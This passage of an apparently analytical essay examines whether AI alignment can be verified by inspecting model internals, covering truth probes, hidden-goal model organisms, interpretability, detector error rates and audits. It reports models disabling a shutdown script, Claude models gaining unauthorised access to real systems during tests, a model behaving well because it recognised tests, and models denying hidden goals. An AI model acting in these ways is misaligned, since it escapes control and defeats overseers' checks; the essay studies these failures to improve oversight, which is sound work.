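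Political censorship is an even harder case for this criterion. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position, and had another model judge which answers were false. The pressure to answer falsely comes from training, so no small change to the prompt removes it. The labels show which answers are false, but not whether the model thinks they are. The models sometimes answered truthfully, which suggests that they have access to the facts, but a model with no settled view could also give a mixture of true and false answers.

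Model organisms rely on the third criterion, and it is easy to confuse acting in a certain way with believing that one does. A model can learn to give wrong answers to maths questions without representing the fact that it does this, much as people can have habits they are unaware of. Hollinsworth and colleagues give roughly this explanation for their probe's poor score on the organism that fails at maths. They may be right, and they cite evidence from activation oracles. But if researchers conclude from a low score that the model lacked the belief, the test can no longer count against the probe. It would be better to establish by an independent method that the model has the belief before testing the probe.

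The probe flagged the Bird Labs organism's denials to enterprise customers but almost never its denials to free-tier users, which raises the question of who holds the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier prompt activates a different persona, which might be said to "believe" that it has no hidden goal. On that view, the third criterion is wrong to attribute the belief to the model rather than to the model in a given context.

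### A state or a pattern

These disputes reflect an older disagreement about what a belief is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes two main traditions.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role in the system. This view makes probing look promising, because researchers can record and alter every activation in a network. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, because the models have states that carry information, affect the output, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They are less sure that these states are beliefs, because a belief has to guide action together with desires, and it should do so in a stable way.

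Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it best explains its behaviour. Its internal workings are not directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to such attributions, since a slight change in wording can make a model behave quite differently. They see two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits the Bird Labs case. Or there might be one stable agent that doesn't always say what it believes.

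Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist view into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then assumed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability p of a yes follows

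log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β are fitted separately for each decision and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

A single value of z can predict a model's answers only if those answers have something in common. For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers put the remaining ones in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Allowing a second hidden number made no detectable difference. Weaker models were much less predictable, and framing affected them more. For example, if missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, testing makes sense when the probability of disease is above one third. A bet that pays two to one has the same threshold, but the weaker models often needed more confidence to bet than to test.

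This is good evidence against the charge of instability, at least for single decisions by strong models, but weaker evidence about what z represents. A model that consistently answered as if the opposite of the truth held would fit the equation just as well. In Jayabahu's game, someone who saw only the conversations with rivals would infer a firm belief in the wrong bit. An interpretationist can reply that the observer should also look at the conversations with allies, but then the attribution depends on having seen the right situations.

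Smolin and Wilder's results also bear on whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single run of it. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked several times how likely the outcome was. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Separate runs of a model therefore share a good deal, but each run's estimates also depend on its own reasoning, so a probe reading from one run is only a rough guide to the next.

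Some writers reject talk of beliefs in language models, or want to restrict it. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which, and that it contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, and people track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these systems have unified beliefs of the human kind, but would keep the word for carefully specified functional roles. Functionalists disagree about which roles matter. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a theory that looks only at behavioural and cognitive dispositions implies that language agents can have beliefs, while psychofunctionalists may deny this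 because the agents' internal workings differ so much from ours.

A third position is that readings from inside a network can't identify a belief until someone has studied behaviour across many situations. Friedman and Duede (2026) defend it in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* by distinguishing belief from acceptance. When designing a bridge, an engineer may accept that it will always carry its maximum load, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, has to be fairly coherent and can extend to many subjects, so a representation of what a model accepts could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. But belief should respond to evidence and not to changes in the practical stakes alone, while acceptance may shift with the stakes. People can also have fragmented beliefs, which guide them in one context and not in another, and a probe tested in only one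 context would miss this fragmentation.

Friedman and Duede conclude that research should begin with behaviour, and they doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to draw such distinctions. Their case for starting with behaviour is persuasive, since every useful control in the truth-probe experiments came from adding a situation in which two explanations predict different things. Their doubt about probes seems to reflect a gap in the data more than a limit of probes. A researcher could take probe readings while raising the penalty for wrongly acting on a statement with the evidence for it held fixed, then while changing the evidence with the penalty held fixed. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the penalty, and altering the decoded representation changed the agent's choices in both conditions, acceptance would be a much less likely explanation.

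## What verifying alignment by inspection would require

An agent is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Verifying this by inspection would require evidence from the agent's internals, not just a record of good behaviour. How hard this is depends on what the inspector wants to conclude. One confirmed example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but estimating how likely flaws are requires a representative sample and a detector with known error rates. To rule flaws out, the inspector needs an argument that covers every situation the agent could meet, including those nobody has tried.

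A search of transcripts in 2026 shows the difference between finding flaws and ruling them out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three such incidents. Those findings were valid regardless of what the scan had missed, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

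### The argument and its premises

Suppose an inspector wants to conclude from an agent's internals that it will never act unacceptably. The argument needs five premises:

1. The inspector has found every decision-relevant feature.
2. Each reading is faithful, so it gives the feature's real value even in situations nobody has tested.
3. Further training does not change what the readings mean.
4. The agent's behaviour follows from the features found.
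5. People can say which features, and which combinations of them, are acceptable grounds for a decision.

If all five hold and every combination that can occur is acceptable, the agent's decisions are acceptable too. If one fails, the agent may still be aligned, but the inspection hasn't shown it. Someone who just wants to find a flaw needs only a faithful reading of one feature in one situation and an intervention showing that the agent uses it.

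### Finding every feature

Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to a complete list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) comes from a Google DeepMind team that used to aim at complete reverse-engineering of neural networks and now considers even near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach". Much of the team's work in 2024 went into sparse autoencoders, which they hoped would give an interpretable account of any activation. Newer designs reduced the approximation error, but an account that leaves out even 1% of the activity may leave out the part that matters, and the team couldn't say how small the error would have to be before the account was good enough.

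Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is far more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

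Cammarata thinks that many neurons only appear to do several unrelated things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to the Titanic and to seemingly unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

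If his estimate is right, it is a large step towards the first premise, but it leaves a remainder of 2–4%, which is 20,000 to 40,000 poles in a network with a million. The share depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts. An inspector looking for flaws can accept a remainder of this size, but someone who wants to rule flaws out has to show that nothing dangerous depends on it. Rare features are the hardest to dismiss. For instance, the Bird Labs organism pursues its hidden goal only with enterprise customers.

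### Readings in untested situations

A complete list of features would be of little use if the readings were wrong where it mattered. For example, some of the truth probes that Jayabahu trained only on conversations with allies gave almost exactly the opposite of the truth in conversations with rivals.

Interpretable components don't seem to solve the problem. Nanda and colleagues predicted that a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. They also warn that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by detecting only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss real strategic deception.

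Small error rates also compound. If an argument relies on 100 readings, and each independently has a 99% chance of being faithful in a new situation, the chance that all 100 are faithful is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Sometimes a probe works only because the researchers know what to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to monitor agents instructed to pursue a secret side task, and added a follow-up question after each action. In one set of tests, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" worked well. In another, which had long episodes, broad questions caused false alarms, so they switched to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" An inspector who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't choose the question this way.

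### After more training

Training an agent against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the agent may learn to change the detector's reading instead of its own behaviour. Training for other purposes can also alter the agent's activations, so a probe that worked on one version of a model needs to be retested on the next.

There are already signs that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Although both findings concern text, and Lindsey takes them as a reason to develop methods that read activations, they show that a method that worked on one model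 may not work on the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### From features to behaviour

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, because an inspector can predict an agent's actions from the features found and count the wrong predictions. In the maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues, more than one move in six went against the decoded map. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed is much better understood, but they still can't explain some of its choices.

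Even a perfect account of the features an agent's decisions depend on may only give probabilities. Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the account might correctly predict that an agent will delete a user's files in one case in 10,000. An inspector who looked only at the most likely action in each situation would miss this.

### Deciding what is acceptable

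A correct reading of a model does not by itself show whether the model is aligned. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all, and it was able to disable the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script, even after the request "please let us shut you down".

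The agent seems to have disabled its own shutdown because its decisions depended on the feature "finish the task", although the behaviour looks like self-protection. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, one to finish the problems and the other to allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Most people would call "finish the task" an acceptable feature, but they might still not accept an agent that disables its own shutdown whenever its instructions are unclear.

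In the cybersecurity incidents, the tests' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Even if an inspector had established beforehand that the agent attacks systems its instructions describe as simulated, they would still need to know how often such instructions are wrong and how much contrary evidence the agent ignores to judge whether that is acceptable. According to a list of criticisms summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the configuration error, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later retreated from that statement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

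Twenty yes-or-no features also have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion, too many for people to judge one at a time. People instead need general rules that are right even for combinations nobody considered.

### A controller that software can check

For small, fully specified problems, a computer can check every case. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) does this for agents with a recurrent network. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a model of an environment that lists the possible states, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and what the agent observes in each state. Several states can look the same to the agent, so it may need memory to act well.

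The method has four steps:

1. Insert a quantised bottleneck into the network's memory, as Koul and colleagues did. The observations in these problems are already discrete, so they need no bottleneck of their own.
2. Run the modified network in the environment and extract a finite-state controller from the recorded steps. Unlike the machines of Koul and colleagues, it gives each action a probability.
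3. Combine the controller with the model of the environment. Every pair of environment state and memory state now leads to other pairs with known probabilities.
4. Use a model checker, a program that examines such systems exhaustively, to decide whether the combination obeys a given rule.

The researchers write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule might require that the agent never enters a certain state, or that it eventually reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9.

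A simplified version of an example in the paper shows what the checker calculates. Suppose an agent has to go up and then down to reach its goal, any other move ends in failure, and both positions look blue. An agent without memory must act the same way at both positions. If it goes up with probability p and down otherwise, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A controller with two memory states can alternate between up and down, so it always succeeds. If each move also has a 4% chance of slipping, which ends in failure, the controller succeeds with probability 0.96² ≈ 0.92 and still satisfies the rule.

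If the rule fails, the checker identifies the states critical to the failure. Carr and colleagues then measure the entropy of the controller's choices in those states to help decide whether to allow more memory states or retrain the network with new data. On standard problems, their controllers came within 2% of the best known values, and the method scaled as much as a thousand times better than established solvers.

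This nearly completes the argument. The rule is defined only over states of the environment, so nobody has to find the agent's features or work out what its memory states mean. The calculation covers every path through the model, including those absent from the simulated runs. If the controller itself runs the agent, later training cannot change it.

If the original network stays in use, though, the proof applies to it only as far as it behaves like the controller. The controller's table comes from a limited set of runs, and the network may act differently in combinations that those runs never reached. Some programs check neural networks directly, but Carr and colleagues object that these programs need computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that they require networks built from one particular type of unit.

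The proof also assumes that the model of the environment is correct. If the real chance of slipping is 6% instead of 4%, the controller in the example succeeds with probability 0.94² ≈ 0.88 and breaks the rule, although the proof contains no mistake. An obstacle missing from the list of states would be worse, because the proof doesn't cover it.

Neither of the things this method needs is available for language-model agents. Nobody has a finite model of the people, websites and programs that such an agent deals with, and nobody can write "does not mislead the user" as a formula over the states of such a model. Narrower rules, such as one against changing files outside a certain folder, are easier to state precisely and can be worth checking or enforcing, but an agent could obey all of them and still mislead its user.

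### What an alarm is worth

If an inspector can't get proof, they can try to estimate how likely flaws are, which requires knowing a detector's error rates and how common the flaw is. In the best case Hollinsworth and colleagues report, their probe caught 94% of a model organism's false denials of its hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3% of another organism's true denials. Suppose someone applies a detector with these rates to 100,000 cases, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad.

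| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Good cases | 2,997 | 96,903 | 99,900 |

About 3% of the alarms (94 of 3,091) are right. The detector is 31 times as likely to flag a bad case as a good one, but good cases are 999 times as common. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%.

Another option is to flag a case only if two detectors agree. If both have the rates above and their errors are independent, they flag about 88 bad cases and 90 good ones, so about half of the flagged cases are bad. However, the pair misses about 12 bad cases instead of 6. The improvement is smaller if the detectors make many of the same mistakes, as two probes trained on similar data probably will.

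An alarm that is right 3% of the time can still help find flaws, though no single alarm is proof of one. A reviewer who reads the 3,091 flagged cases, about 3% of the material, will find 94 of the 100 bad ones.

The same arithmetic shows how much reassurance to take from silence. In terms of odds,

odds after no alarm = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The inspector asks the model about that goal, the model denies having it, and the detector doesn't flag the denial.

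| Recall | False-positive rate | Chance of a hidden goal after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 9.7% |

The first row uses the figures for the Bird Labs organism. The other two use the best and worst results of the same kind of probe on the seven organisms from earlier work. At the lowest recall, the inspector learns almost nothing when the probe detects nothing. For a goal that nobody has found in any model, the inspector can't know which row applies.

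### What a clean record is worth

Testing an agent many times and finding no failures also gives an estimate, without any need to read its activations. If the agent fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean trials, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

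The formula assumes that the inspector notices every failure. If the inspector notices only a fraction r of them, the bound becomes 3/(rn). After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so four known cases can't show that the search catches much more than half. Unnoticed incidents may also be harder to spot than the known ones.

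The trials must also resemble real use, and a capable model may be able to tell the difference. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations for awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Because the activations were altered, this result doesn't show how often the unaltered model misbehaves in ordinary use, but it does show that the 0% was no basis for a bound of 3/n. It is also one of the clearest cases in which access to a model's internals corrected a conclusion drawn from its behaviour.

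### Audits with a known answer

Marks and colleagues directly tested what inspection can do in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden goal through further training and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three also had access to its internals and training data.

Access therefore made a difference, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the internals and how much from the training data. The later audit with natural language autoencoders separates the two better, because its AI auditors could succeed using descriptions of activations without any training data.

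Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary, methods that read a model's internals did not make an AI agent better at auditing other models. One possible reason is that an auditor has to decide when to use a tool and which of its many outputs to follow up, so even an accurate tool may not lead to a better report.

In monitoring, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning.

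| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 episodes | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 episodes | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Access to the activations raised the scores by a point or less. Cost is the stronger argument for probes here, since the text monitors were orders of magnitude more expensive to run. But the SHADE-Arena comparison omits some of the strongest possible monitors because models such as Claude Opus 5.5 blocked too many of the requests. The agents were also told to pursue the side task, and an agent that formed such a plan by itself might have different activations.

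All of these audits measure how well people or programs find a planted flaw. They are weaker evidence of how well either can rule flaws out. Auditors who know that a model has a hidden goal will keep looking until they find it, whereas in a real audit they have to decide when to stop. Measuring that decision would require a test that includes some models with nothing hidden in them.

### Where researchers stand

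Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most thorough public attempt to argue that a company's models are safe in this respect, but it does not claim to have verified this by inspection. It argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training the models received, and the company's alignment assessment. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

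The four grounds each provide moderate evidence, but they are not fully independent, so they make a weaker case together than they would if they were. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were free of hidden misalignment, and the company had to judge that with similar methods. The report also notes that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes, which would weaken more than one of the four grounds.

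In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agree, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They think so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

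We can consistently call a risk low and say that no one has ruled it out. But a low estimate that depends on limited capabilities holds only while they stay limited, so it gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

Verifying alignment by inspection would require a full understanding of a neural network's mechanisms. Lindsey writes that this used to be the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. The company already uses monitors supported by tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

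Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and using complicated ones only if those fail. They value sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for, but prefer a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study. In an interview with Wiblin for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda said he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he doubts that interpretability will ever provide the "robust guarantees" some people want, though he thinks it has already achieved useful things.

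Some replies to the DeepMind post defend the older ambition. One critic argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by working backwards from a practical benefit. The critic's concern is that a field that accepts only projects likely to be useful within ten years may never produce the theory needed to rule out misalignment. Another reply is that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce the risk substantially even if nothing ever "solves" alignment. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should continue with basic science, and they don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with enough time and investment.

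Cammarata draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they misread a few early examples. One was InceptionV1, an image classifier used as a standard test case, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He now wants researchers to use AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits on a large scale. He calls all this a working hypothesis. His percentages describe what single neurons respond to, and predicting what an agent will do when thousands of them act together would take much more.
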